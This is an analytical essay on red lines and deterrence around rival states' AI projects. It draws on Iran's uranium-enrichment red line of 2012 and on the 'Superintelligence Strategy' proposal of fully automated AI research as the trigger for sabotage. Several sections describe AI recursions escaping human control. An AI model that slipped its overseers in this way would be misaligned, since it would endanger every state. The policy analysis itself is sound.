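# Red lines for AI projects that rival states might act to stop

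## Red lines, triggers and how to judge them

A red line is a limit that one state sets on another's conduct, whether stated or understood, with the warning that crossing it will bring a response. Governments have drawn red lines around territory, the use of chemical weapons and the making of nuclear weapons. In recent years, several writers on security have proposed them for the development of artificial intelligence (AI). David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI work. It starts from a 2023 TIME article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on such work, with airstrikes on data centres as the last resort against a country that broke it. In 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google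 head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposed that rival powers hold one another back by threatening sabotage.

Such a threat needs a trigger, an observable development that counts as crossing the line. At a border, the trigger is troops crossing it. AI has no agreed equivalent. Candidates include an amount of computing power, a skill that the software has acquired, a way of doing research, and the size of a rival's lead. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper on defence planning, says it is not clear what states' red lines on AI are.

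The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international campaign, also uses the phrase. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the campaign's workshops converged on six areas of concern, including mass manipulation, children's safety and lethal autonomous weapons. Much of that debate is about regulation that would require a developer to show, before a model reaches the market, that it lacks some forbidden capability. A red line between rival states instead depends on what one government expects another to do to its projects.

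### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

Deterrence is the use of a threat to persuade a rival not to take an action. A state can deter by denial, which means persuading the rival that the attempt would fail, or by punishment, which means threatening harm that would leave the rival worse off even if the attempt succeeded. Corrupting a rival's AI system during development would be denial, while economic sanctions or strikes on targets unrelated to AI would be punishment. Mazarr, Chan and colleagues (2018) point out in *What Deters and Why* that most policies mix the two in practice.

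Their study, which the RAND Corporation produced for the US Army, also gives some reason to care about where a line lies and how plainly a government states it. The study examined 39 cases since 1945 in which the United States tried to deter attacks on other countries, and found no failures where Washington had been entirely clear about its interests and intentions. That should give some encouragement to anyone who hopes to draw a line around AI, but the study covered only large-scale conventional attacks, which are hard to mistake for anything else, and left out more ambiguous aggression. It also ranked the aggressor's motivation above clarity, because weakly motivated states are easy to deter, while one that feels desperately threatened may be impossible to deter however well its opponent has drawn the line.

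### Why a state might fear a rival's AI project

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across most intellectual work. Definitions vary. OpenAI's, for example, refers to highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, so its test is partly economic. Superintelligence, which lies further off, is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* defines it as AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, whereas *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) refers to systems that "vastly exceed" human capabilities. A government deciding when to order an attack would want to know which definition applied.

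Training compute measures the effort that goes into a model, as opposed to the ability that comes out. Developers train a model by passing data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, its parameters, over and over again. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

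where tokens are the fragments of text in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and ten trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The figure counts work done and says nothing about speed, so a smaller data centre can reach the same total by running for longer.

A state could fear that a rival's AI project will succeed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses, with some doubt, the claim that sole possession of very powerful AI would confer a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. New weapons might undermine even a nuclear deterrent. Even if the claim is doubtful, foreign governments may still fear for their countries' survival, and they will act on that fear.

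Rival states could also fear that the project's creators will lose control of a superintelligent system, which would harm other countries too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI (Barnett and Scher, 2025), lists both fears as motives for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja add that loss of control would alarm a country's allies as well as its enemies. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term "destabilizing AI project" for one that raises either fear strongly enough.

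Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the result to be Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each power hesitates to bid for AI dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt. The name echoes the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, but MAIM relies on preventive action before the feared system exists rather than retaliation after an attack, so the trigger matters far more. A nuclear attack is recognisable without a definition, but a stage in a research programme can look like ordinary business to the people carrying it out and like a bid for supremacy to those watching from abroad.

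Both sides must also share some beliefs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a state will slow its own work only if it sees a substantial risk of sabotage or military escalation. That may depend mostly on whether it thinks its adversaries regard AI beyond a certain point as extremely dangerous or decisive. A government that dismisses superintelligence as marketing hype, and assumes its rivals do too, has little reason to take any red line seriously.

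### Capability, activity and intent

Triggers for AI fall into three kinds. A capability-based trigger depends on what a system can do. Barnett and Scher give the example of a model reaching an advanced level of skill in cyber operations. Industry has a precedent in what the Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls if-then commitments. For example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must ensure that consumers cannot easily get it to do so. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes existing thresholds of this sort as largely qualitative or capability-based. A company can tolerate some vagueness in a rule it applies to its own products, but the same vagueness between two hostile states could determine whether one attacks the other.

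Capabilities are also hard to predict. Developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding flaws in software, Abecassis notes, and work after the main training run can raise a model's abilities in ways they did not foresee. A foreign intelligence service would have to track these changes from a distance.

An activity-based trigger depends on what a developer is doing, regardless of the results so far. The leading example is intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which many AI systems design their successors. Another is training a model with more than a set amount of compute. Activities need premises, equipment and time, so outsiders have some chance of detecting them in progress. But an activity is only a proxy for danger, since an enormous training run may produce a harmless model.

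An intent-based trigger depends on what a state is trying to achieve, such as an open bid to build superintelligence in order to dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to proposing one when they argue that the pursuit of such dominance can count as an act of war. They would infer intent partly from conduct: a rival that armoured its AI projects against sabotage and shrugged off every demand for transparency would, in their view, have confirmed its belligerence. (It might also just be afraid of sabotage.)

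The case for looking at intent is that the other indicators mean little without it. In *Red Lines and Green Lights*, Lebovic (2016) criticises Cold War arguments over arms control for dwelling on force balances and treaty loopholes while neglecting the Soviet goals that gave them their significance. He sees the same preference for tangible indicators in American policy towards Iran's nuclear programme. But history suggests that intentions are hard to date. Mazarr and colleagues report that case studies of large-scale territorial aggression generally cannot identify a single moment when leaders decided on war. The conviction grew gradually, sometimes over years, and the participants themselves later had trouble saying when they had decided. A government could come to seek AI dominance in a similarly gradual way.

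All three kinds of red line can apply to a single data centre. Suppose a rival fills a new one with advanced chips. Putting thousands of AI researchers to work there would be an activity. The resulting model might or might not have a dangerous skill, and the ministry funding the project might want a weapon or a cheaper health service.

### Absolute and relative lines

A red line can be absolute or relative, whatever its trigger. An absolute line is the same for every state, regardless of who is ahead. A relative line depends on the position of the state that draws it, which might, for instance, forbid any rival to be more than a year ahead of it. A limit on models with a certain level of hacking skill is absolute, but it becomes relative if it forbids a rival to have such a model only until the state that drew the line has a defence against it.

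The choice of red line depends partly on what a state fears. Loss of control over AI threatens everybody, including the country responsible, so a limit meant to prevent it ought to bind all projects, including the state's own. A state that fears domination is worried about the gap between its AI capabilities and a rival's. *Demonstrating Restraint* mentions the possibility that a small initial lead in AI would compound into a much larger one. If so, the state would have to act while the gap still looked harmless.

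A rival can cross a relative line without doing anything new if the state that drew it falls behind. The rival also cannot tell how close it is to the line without knowing how advanced the other side's programme is, which is likely to be secret.

### Three conditions for a red line

Abecassis draws on the deterrence literature for a checklist of seven conditions, four about the threat and three about the red line. The four about the threat are that the state making it has the means to carry it out, that it has the will to do so, that the penalty would outweigh what the rival stands to gain, and that the rival responds to penalties and gains at all.

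1. The rival cannot reach the unwanted result without crossing the line.
2. The state making the threat can monitor whether the rival has crossed it.
3. That state can communicate the line clearly.

These three conditions are the test for each case that follows, beginning with Iran's enrichment of uranium. Abecassis illustrates them with American efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the implicit red line is the start of a large-scale attack. China cannot invade without crossing that line, and crossing it is the act the United States wants to prevent. The strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and an invasion would need so many ships and troops that it would be very hard to hide from satellites. Under its policy of strategic ambiguity, the United States leaves open whether it would fight, but both governments know what would count as an invasion.

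The line works less well if the aim is to prevent Chinese control of Taiwan by any route. A blockade, the seizure of a small outlying island or years of mounting pressure could all bring control nearer without a large-scale attack. Abecassis cites Taiwan and Ukraine as places where these salami tactics, advances that are each too small to justify a response, are already familiar.

Evasion of red lines is a serious worry with AI because developers can substitute one input for another. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, cost considerably less to develop than leading American models and needed much less infrastructure, which its developers partly credited to better algorithms. A government that watched only chips and data centres could have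 missed this progress.

Monitoring can go wrong in both directions. Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and order sabotage, when the chips were for a nationwide cloud computing service. In the opposite case they fail to notice a powerful new model design and do nothing. Speed matters as much as accuracy. Barnett and Scher make stability depend on breakout time, the time that a country needs to advance in secret beyond the permitted level of capability. Roughly, the line is useful only if

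time to detect + time to decide + time to disrupt < breakout time.

A government that takes three months to notice a crossing, one month to agree on a response and two weeks to carry it out can't rely on a line with a breakout time of four months, even if every rival would have to cross it. The government can watch more closely or draw the line at an earlier stage. Abecassis prefers an earlier line, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, and accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI.

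Experts disagree about how clearly states must communicate their red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" would be too vacuous a threshold to shape a rival's expectations, but deny that deterrence requires precise lines fixed in advance. They point out that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, although nobody has specified how destructive an attack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. This is weak evidence, since rivals may have held back for other reasons. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), instead specifies when force may follow, on the reasoning that clarity about the incentives makes the agreement more effective.

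History gives some support to the drafters. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, collected data on land grabs since 1918 and found that two-thirds of them targeted a grey area, such as an island awkwardly placed between two countries or an ambiguous border. Software has no exact counterpart to this geographical kind of grey area, but the behaviour Altman describes, taking whatever the line does not plainly cover, requires only a vague line and a motive.

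Precise red lines can also miss the danger they are meant to prevent. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that the researchers interviewed were divided over red lines for autonomous AI research, and that even supporters saw difficulties. A threshold such as "autonomous self-improvement" names the danger but is hard to measure. But as one participant put it, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk that prompted it. A ceiling on training compute is easy to state and comparatively easy to check, yet a project could stay below it and still produce the system everyone feared.

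## Iran's enrichment programme and the red line of 2012

The best-known attempt to set a numerical red line for a dual-use technology concerned uranium enrichment. The centrifuges that make fuel for power stations can also make the explosive material for a bomb if they run for longer. In September 2012 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, held up a cartoon of a bomb at the UN General Assembly and drew a red line across it. Iran kept its uranium stock below that line for about a year, until an interim agreement in November 2013, but expanded its nuclear programme during that time.

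### Enrichment levels

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and almost all the rest is the heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it through thousands of centrifuges, each of which separates the two isotopes slightly. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, some research reactors use about 20%, and weapons usually use about 90%.

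Most of the work of enrichment is done at low percentages. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. The centrifuges have to remove about 825 of the other atoms to reach 4%, another 140 to reach 20%, and only 27 more to reach 90%. A country with a stock of 20% uranium has therefore done more than nine-tenths of the work of making weapons material.

### What Netanyahu declared

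Netanyahu (2012), in *PM Netanyahu's Speech to the United Nations General Assembly in New York*, divided the route to a bomb into three stages: collecting enough low-enriched uranium, then enough medium-enriched uranium, then enough highly enriched uranium for a first weapon. He said Iran had finished the first stage, would finish the second by the following spring or summer, and would then need a few months, or possibly a few weeks, to finish the third. He wanted the red line placed before the end of the second stage.

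He also explained why he had chosen enrichment over other parts of the programme. Iran could build a detonator in under a year in a classroom-sized workshop, he said, and intelligence agencies might never find it. Enriching enough uranium for a bomb took years and thousands of centrifuges, in large plants that Israel could see and attack. This choice meets two of Abecassis's three conditions fairly well. Nobody can build a uranium bomb without enriched uranium, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were already measuring Iran's declared stock and publishing the results.

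The line met the condition of clarity less well, because the speech contained no figure in kilograms and others had to work one out. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. Uranium enriched to 20% contains that much in 125 kilograms, or in about 185 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride gas. Some uranium-235 is lost in further enrichment, so analysts generally put the limit at about 240 kilograms of gas.

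News reports also differed on the stage at which the line fell. The Forward's *Netanyahu Calls for ‘Clear Red Line’ on Iran* placed it at nearly enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. Israel National News' *Netanyahu draws the line* reported that Iran would face attack once it had a bomb's worth of uranium enriched to 90%. The drawing probably caused the confusion, because its 90% mark showed progress towards a bomb rather than the level of enrichment. An Iranian official who relied on the second report would have thought that the country had another stage to go before reaching the line.

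President Obama's red line was an Iranian nuclear weapon, whereas Netanyahu's was the capability to make one. Hymans and Gratias trace this difference to Netanyahu's implicit assumption that having enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb is practically the same as having the bomb. Lebovic adds a military reason. Israel lacked America's bunker-busting bombs and refuelling aircraft, so it needed to act before Iran's facilities were beyond its reach, while the United States could wait.

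Setting the red line at a nuclear test would not have been safe. A test is the clearest signal available because it is very hard to mistake for anything else, and Lebovic takes the case for that standard seriously. But Iran could have stockpiled and dispersed material for several bombs before testing one, and an attacker would then have faced far more targets than there were enrichment plants.

### How Iran stayed below the line

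The limit applied to a stock, which Iran could reduce without stopping production. By August 2012, according to IAEA figures, Iran had made about 190 kilograms of gas enriched to nearly 20% and had set aside about half of that for conversion into uranium oxide, a solid used in fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Centrifuges cannot process the oxide. Iran could have turned much of it back into gas, but this would have taken time and inspectors would probably have noticed.

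By November 2013 Iran had produced over 400 kilograms of 20% enriched uranium in all and held just under 200 as gas, so whether it had crossed a line at 240 kilograms depends on which amount is counted. An interim agreement that month required Iran to eliminate its stock of 20% gas. Iran had also gone from a couple of hundred centrifuges when negotiations began a decade earlier to almost 20,000. Lebovic considers growth in the capacity to make low-enriched uranium at least as great a threat as growth in the 20% stock, because that capacity could eventually supply a large arsenal.

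It is hard to know how much the red line influenced Iran. Iran had begun converting the gas before Netanyahu spoke, the reactor did need fuel, and sanctions were hurting Iran's economy. The election of Hassan Rouhani as president in 2013 also made Iran more willing to negotiate.

### Salami tactics

Salami tactics exploit the fact that a state will rarely carry out a serious threat over a minor offence. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the term back to at least the late 1940s and the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who boasted that he had got rival parties to slice away their own members. The economist and strategist Thomas Schelling applied the idea to the Cold War.

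In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling credits children with inventing salami tactics. A child who has been told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it. If nobody objects, he stands up, reasoning that no more of him is wet than before. Then he wades about, going a little deeper each time, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

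The method depends on some offences being too small for anyone to punish. No country starts a war because a few drunken soldiers have wandered across its border. A rival can therefore try a small trespass and call it an accident if it meets resistance. If it meets none, it has set a precedent, and the next trespass can start from there. Schelling argues that this works where minor and major violations differ only in degree, because no single step clearly calls for a response. Enrichment fits this description well, since both the enrichment level and the size of the stockpile can rise a little at a time.

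Salami tactics do not always work. Schelling thought that the Soviet Union had used them in Cuba without realising that American patience was limited. He suggested that a state unable to define its commitments exactly might benefit from a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable, because rivals would then be less tempted to exploit the loopholes, though this approach is less attractive when being unreasonable would mean bombing a nuclear plant.

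A state can also take what it wants in a single step. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, compares three ways a robber can get a rich man's wallet: shoot him and take it, threaten him until he hands it over, or grab it and bet that he won't fight to get it back. The third is a fait accompli, which requires no credible threat, but the gain has to be small enough for the victim to let it go.

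Altman's data suggest that states get much more territory by seizing it than by making threats. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* quotes his count of 112 successful land grabs from 1918 to 2016, against only thirteen publicly declared threats that won any territory. He also found 36 seizures of islands since 1918, only one of which, in the Falklands, led to war. A newer dataset covers 175 attempts at conquest and runs to 2024, and the Dickey Center at Dartmouth College reports that small seizures have become the main kind.

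These figures show how many times each method succeeded, but not its success rate, and they leave out threats made in private. The record also contains few cases of a state taking repeated slices from the same neighbour, so it supports the general point about small gains better than the salami metaphor. Some states also misjudge how much they can take, and according to the Dickey Center, such misjudgements have started many of the wars since 1945.

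### Four weaknesses in a red line

Altman argues that red lines are especially vulnerable to this behaviour if they have any of four weaknesses. An arbitrary line sits at a point no different from the points on either side. An imprecise line leaves doubt about where it falls. An incomplete line leaves open another way to the forbidden result, and an unverifiable line can be crossed without anyone being sure that it has been. The geographical grey areas in his data on land grabs are examples.

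The 2012 line had all four weaknesses to some extent. It was less arbitrary than most numerical limits, since a bomb's worth of material is a meaningful amount, but an extra kilogram at that point would hardly have looked like a reason for war. The press reports show how imprecise the line was. It was also incomplete, because Iran could convert its 20% gas and add centrifuges, and because a ban on one kind of uranium doesn't cover plutonium, the other common bomb material.

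The line's greatest strength was that inspectors could verify whether Iran had crossed it, but only at sites they knew about. Netanyahu told the General Assembly that intelligence agencies had missed a large enrichment plant under a mountain for over two years. He was warning against relying on them to find a detonator workshop, but the same failure is a reason to doubt that they would find every centrifuge.

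A more precise line would have addressed only one of these problems. Altman calls a clear declaratory policy "no panacea" and often prefers tripwires, such as troops stationed where an attacker would have to fight them. An enrichment hall has no exact equivalent, although an inspector whose expulsion would raise an immediate alarm comes close.

### What a red line permits

Any threat implies a promise not to carry it out if the other side complies. Schelling's example is "One more step and I shoot", which can deter someone only if he believes he will be safe if he stops. Lebovic warns that a government that spells out a red line may unintentionally signal that its rival can "snuggle up to the line", and may then have to act if the rival crosses it, mainly to preserve its own credibility, as critics said of Obama's warning to Syria over chemical weapons.

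The Carnegie Endowment had raised a similar objection in February 2012, when the Obama administration was singling out enrichment above 90% as a decisive sign. Carnegie argued that the administration gave the impression it would tolerate warhead design and testing by saying nothing comparable about them.

Iran's later conduct fits Lebovic's argument in one respect. In 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60% but went no higher. On the arithmetic above, that leaves very little work to reach 90%, so Iran could approach a weapon while still denying that it was making one. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) describes countries' position at this threshold as a growing policy challenge.

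Weapons design is a less convincing example of a green light. American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003, so there is little sign that it rushed to use the permission Carnegie worried about. *Blocking the Breakout* (2024), by JINSA, a Washington advocacy group that urges a tougher policy on Iran, describes later disclosures that Iran was using computers to model a nuclear weapon. American officials reportedly responded with a private warning, so Washington had evidently not agreed to this work, even if the public line left it out.

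A threat also works partly by assuring the other state that it won't be attacked if it stays within the line. If Iran had expected an attack whatever it did, it would have had no reason to convert its 20% enriched gas. Netanyahu expected a clear line to make Iran back down and so give sanctions and diplomacy more time. The line held for about a year, until the interim agreement, and arguably did what he expected, even though Iran used the year to install more centrifuges.

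### Which line the attackers acted on

In 2015 Iran and six world powers agreed on much tighter limits. Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and operate about 5,000 older centrifuges. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018. From 2019 Iran exceeded one limit after another, usually announcing each step, and in 2021 it began enriching to 60%. Nobody bombed its enrichment plants in response. By June 2025 Iran had far exceeded Netanyahu's 2012 limit. It had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the IAEA, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

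Meanwhile, the declared American line was moving in the other direction. NPEC's *Will an Iran Deal Make Nuclear Proliferation Great Again* recounts that in the spring of 2025 the American envoy Steve Witkoff suggested keeping the 3.67% cap and within a day demanded an end to all enrichment. In May he ruled out "even 1% of an enrichment capability", as quoted in *Witkoff’s latest ‘zero enrichment’ red line has zero chance of working* (Parsi, 2025). Parsi predicted that Iran would see the demand as a trap.

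Iran had been enriching uranium since 2006, so this red line could not deter it from starting. Schelling uses the term "compellence" for threats meant to make a rival do something rather than prevent it from acting. Compellence is harder to manage than deterrence because a demand to "go back" does not specify how far, and without a deadline the rival can put off complying indefinitely. President Trump had given Iran about two months to reach a deal. Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, just after the deadline passed, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June.

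The attacks came closest to enforcing the demand for zero enrichment. Israel also cited new steps towards a weapon, although American intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one. But Iran had defied the demand for zero enrichment for nineteen years, and had passed the 2012 limit without an attack on its plants. An outsider could not have predicted the date of the strikes from any of the declared lines. The deadline was a better guide, and perhaps so was the weakness of Iran's air defences and allies after the fighting of 2024.

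The strikes did not end the dispute over enrichment. At talks in Pakistan, Vice President JD Vance again demanded that Iran end all enrichment and dismantle its major plants, according to *Let's review the red lines Iran is still rejecting*, a Washington Examiner opinion column from the war of 2026. JINSA (2026) complains that American diplomacy and force had both concentrated on known enrichment sites and so produced incomplete and temporary results. JINSA has long wanted a more aggressive policy, but its criticism follows from the reasoning of 2012, when Netanyahu chose enrichment because its plants were easy to find. That choice offered no protection against the parts of the programme that were harder to find.

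### Breakout time

For most of this period, officials judged Iran's progress by its breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The concept that Barnett and Scher apply to AI comes from here. In simplified form,

breakout time ≈ enrichment work remaining ÷ work the centrifuges can do per year.

Engineers measure this work in separative work units. Starting from natural uranium, a bomb's worth takes roughly 5,000 of them, and one of Iran's older centrifuges can do a little under one a year. The 5,000 machines allowed by the 2015 deal would therefore have needed about a year. With a large enough stock of 20% uranium they would have needed only about 300 units, or roughly three weeks of work. (Real operations would take longer, since the operators would have to reconfigure the machines.)

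Estimates of Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, changed with its programme. *Defining Our Red Lines* (Singh, 2012) cites an October 2012 estimate of as little as two to four months. The 2015 deal lengthened this to a year and, as *Seeing Red in Trump's Iran Strategy* (Brewer and Nephew, 2019) notes, also gave inspectors access throughout the fuel cycle. By the end of 2021 it was probably down to a month, according to *A Redline for Iran?* (Brewer and Miller, 2021).

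Breakout time covers only the production of uranium for a bomb. Brewer and Miller thought that Iran would need another year or two to produce a weapon that a missile could carry, and that this work would be much harder to detect because inspectors did not track it. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University, which considers breakout deadlines arbitrary, argues that if Iran openly rushed to build a bomb, the IAEA would report it within days. It thinks Iran would be more likely to use secret facilities, whose centrifuges would not be included in the calculation. Lebovic doubts the value of extra warning. He argues that the United States did not need a year to prepare an attack on known sites and that new sanctions would take longer than a year to work, so asking for a year's warning suggested that Washington was unsure whether it would act.

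Iran's enrichment programme was easier to monitor than AI projects are. Inspectors can weigh and seal uranium, and moving it leaves no copy behind, whereas an AI model is a file that its owner or a thief can copy. No international inspectorate has access to the leading AI projects of rival powers, and a company can hand its research over to AI one task at a time, without producing anything as easy to count as gas cylinders.

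Computing power is the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium, and it allows a similar calculation. If 100,000 advanced chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they will complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a little under ten months. But nobody knows how much computation makes a superintelligence the way physicists know roughly how much enriched uranium makes a bomb. Better algorithms, like DeepSeek's, could also reduce the amount required, and if AI systems were doing the research, those improvements might come faster over time.

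## Fully automated AI research as the line in "Superintelligence Strategy"

If AI systems took over improving AI, a government could no longer tell how close a rival was to superintelligence by counting the rival's chips. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this an intelligence recursion and consider it one of the most dangerous steps a state could take. The start of a recursion is the closest they come to naming a trigger for the sabotage that rival states would threaten.

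### From AI-assisted research to a recursion

In an intelligence recursion, AI systems do all the work of AI research and use the results to build their successors, which then take over the research. In AI-assisted research, by contrast, people still choose the questions and judge the answers, while software writes code or runs experiments. Alan Turing raised an early version of the idea in 1951, when he suggested that a machine with human abilities would soon surpass us, and the mathematician I. J. Good later warned of an "intelligence explosion".

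The process is usually called recursive self-improvement, which suggests a single program rewriting its own code. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer "recursion" because they expect a population of AIs to design the next generation together. This matters for a red line because a population needs a large number of chips, which makes it easier to look for.

"Superintelligence Strategy" gives the example of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times the pace of a human, and whose owner makes 10,000 copies of it. Together, the copies would do the work of a million researchers working around the clock. The paper assumes an overall speedup of only ten times, which would still fit a decade of progress into a year. This caution is sensible because experiments have to wait for chips, however many researchers there are, and copies of one model may well have the same ideas.

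The speedup might also grow. Suppose the first new generation takes six months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before:

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months.

Every generation, however many there were, would arrive within a year. No real process could continue like that forever, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect an explosion only if the cycles are fast enough and do not soon level off. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, said full automation might only keep AI improving at its current rate. It found limited evidence on whether the partial automation so far had sped up progress. Anthropic's tests showed its latest models on a steeper trend of improvement, while tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration.

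### Why a recursion would threaten other states

In April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China about six months behind the United States in AI, and doubted that either country would gain a large enough lead to dominate the other. A recursion could stretch such a gap, because

lead in progress = lead in time × speed of research.

If a recursion makes AI research ten times faster, a country that starts one six months before its rival will have made five years of progress, at the old pace, by the time the rival begins. A commenter defending "Superintelligence Strategy" under Wildeford and Delaney's article uses this reasoning to explain why attempting a recursion would be a bid for dominance when other AI development might not be. The rival could still catch up by stealing the leader's models, which Wildeford and Delaney thought China could very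 likely do if it wanted to.

The leader would then have to turn its advantage into military power. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation. Some of the resulting weapons, such as a cyberweapon that could disable a country's infrastructure, might leave nuclear deterrence intact. Others, such as a means of tracking every missile submarine or mobile launcher, would undermine it and leave rivals at the leader's mercy. This is the most speculative part of the argument. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate over artificial superintelligence (ASI), Delaney notes that a state can keep its nuclear command systems off any network, and that even an ingenious attack might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

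A recursion could also go wrong for the state that starts it. Its engineers would give AI systems wide freedom to design their successors, and the work might soon move too fast for anyone to follow. Engineers usually make a technology safe by testing it and fixing what fails, but nobody could test the later stages of a recursion at full scale without risking losing control of the AI. Safeguards are unreliable even for existing AI, so Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control the likely result of a full-speed attempt.

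The main reason for making fully automated AI research the trigger is that a rival has something to fear whether the engineers succeed or fail. If American engineers kept control of their AI, the United States might gain a decisive advantage, and if they lost control, everybody would be in danger. Officials in Beijing would therefore have reason to worry without knowing how competent the engineers were. But the engineers might also keep control and find that the gains soon levelled off, in which case an attack would have stopped only an expensive research programme.

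Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect fear of an accident to hold states back. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Leaders who thought they were losing an AI race might accept a risk of more than 10%, on the Cold War reasoning that defeat would be worse. The threat of sabotage gives them another reason to hesitate.

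### How the authors state the trigger

Abecassis complains that "Superintelligence Strategy" does not define its red line precisely. The paper itself lists defining "escalation thresholds" among the open-ended problems that states will have to keep working on. It is most specific in an appendix, which rejects AGI as a threshold. The appendix argues that AGI will not arrive on a clear date, because AI acquires abilities unevenly and might automate much of the economy before it can fold clothes. It proposes watching instead for three "critical capabilities": highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research and development.

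Only some of these capabilities are triggers for sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about virology mainly because terrorists might use it, and they propose keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists. In their summary of threats and responses, they reserve deterrence for new superweapons and for a recursion that escapes control. The appendix also lists capabilities rather than activities such as a recursion. A company could own a model capable of running its research without starting a recursion, if it left its scientists in charge.

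In a later post on X that Abecassis quotes, Hendrycks gave "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research" as an example of a red line. He called this the most credible path to superintelligence and predicted that it would take months, during which rivals could detect and disrupt it. This line is much more usable than a "destabilizing AI project", though states could still disagree about what counts as "thousands" or "fully".

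A red line that covers only fully automated AI research gives a state more reason to comply than a general threat against its AI programme. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected that a state loses about as much by halting its own AI programme as by having it sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. But a state that gives up only fully automated research keeps the rest of its AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that tying sabotage to the riskiest methods would steer even a determined rival towards safer ones.

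### The dispute over lateness and speed

Abecassis argues that a recursion is about the latest point at which a state could act. Companies already use AI that writes software on its own, and nobody proposes attacking them for it. He fears that very little would separate this acceptable use from something like a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. He adds that a recursion might happen too quickly for outsiders to identify it and respond.

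Hendrycks and Khoja take him to mean days or weeks. They answer that most projections allow months to years for a recursion to produce superintelligence, which they think would give rivals plenty of time. But to show that AI companies take the idea seriously, they also quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". A decade in a month is a speedup of 120 times. Altman was only speculating, but a government can't plan for the slower figure alone.

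Even a slower recursion could make a lot of progress before anyone stopped it. Suppose superintelligence is a year off and a rival government needs four and a half months to notice the recursion, agree on a response and carry it out. The rival acts in time, but at tenfold speed the project has made 45 months' worth of progress by then. Sabotage would not necessarily erase that progress, because copies of the improved models might survive elsewhere and the next attempt could start from them.

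Delaney thinks that an American recursion lasting months to years would probably give China both time to respond and a reason to. China would find out about a very fast recursion too late, while a very slow one might never put the United States far enough ahead to justify an attack.

As a fallback, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if a recursion proves too close to superintelligence to serve as the trigger, states could add earlier red lines with wider safety margins and enforce them through inspections and other kinds of transparency. Abecassis had already found a circularity in this plan. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but without inspections a state can't tell when to carry out the threat. He suggests that the state might have to threaten targets unconnected with dangerous AI work, and expects other states to resist that as blackmail.

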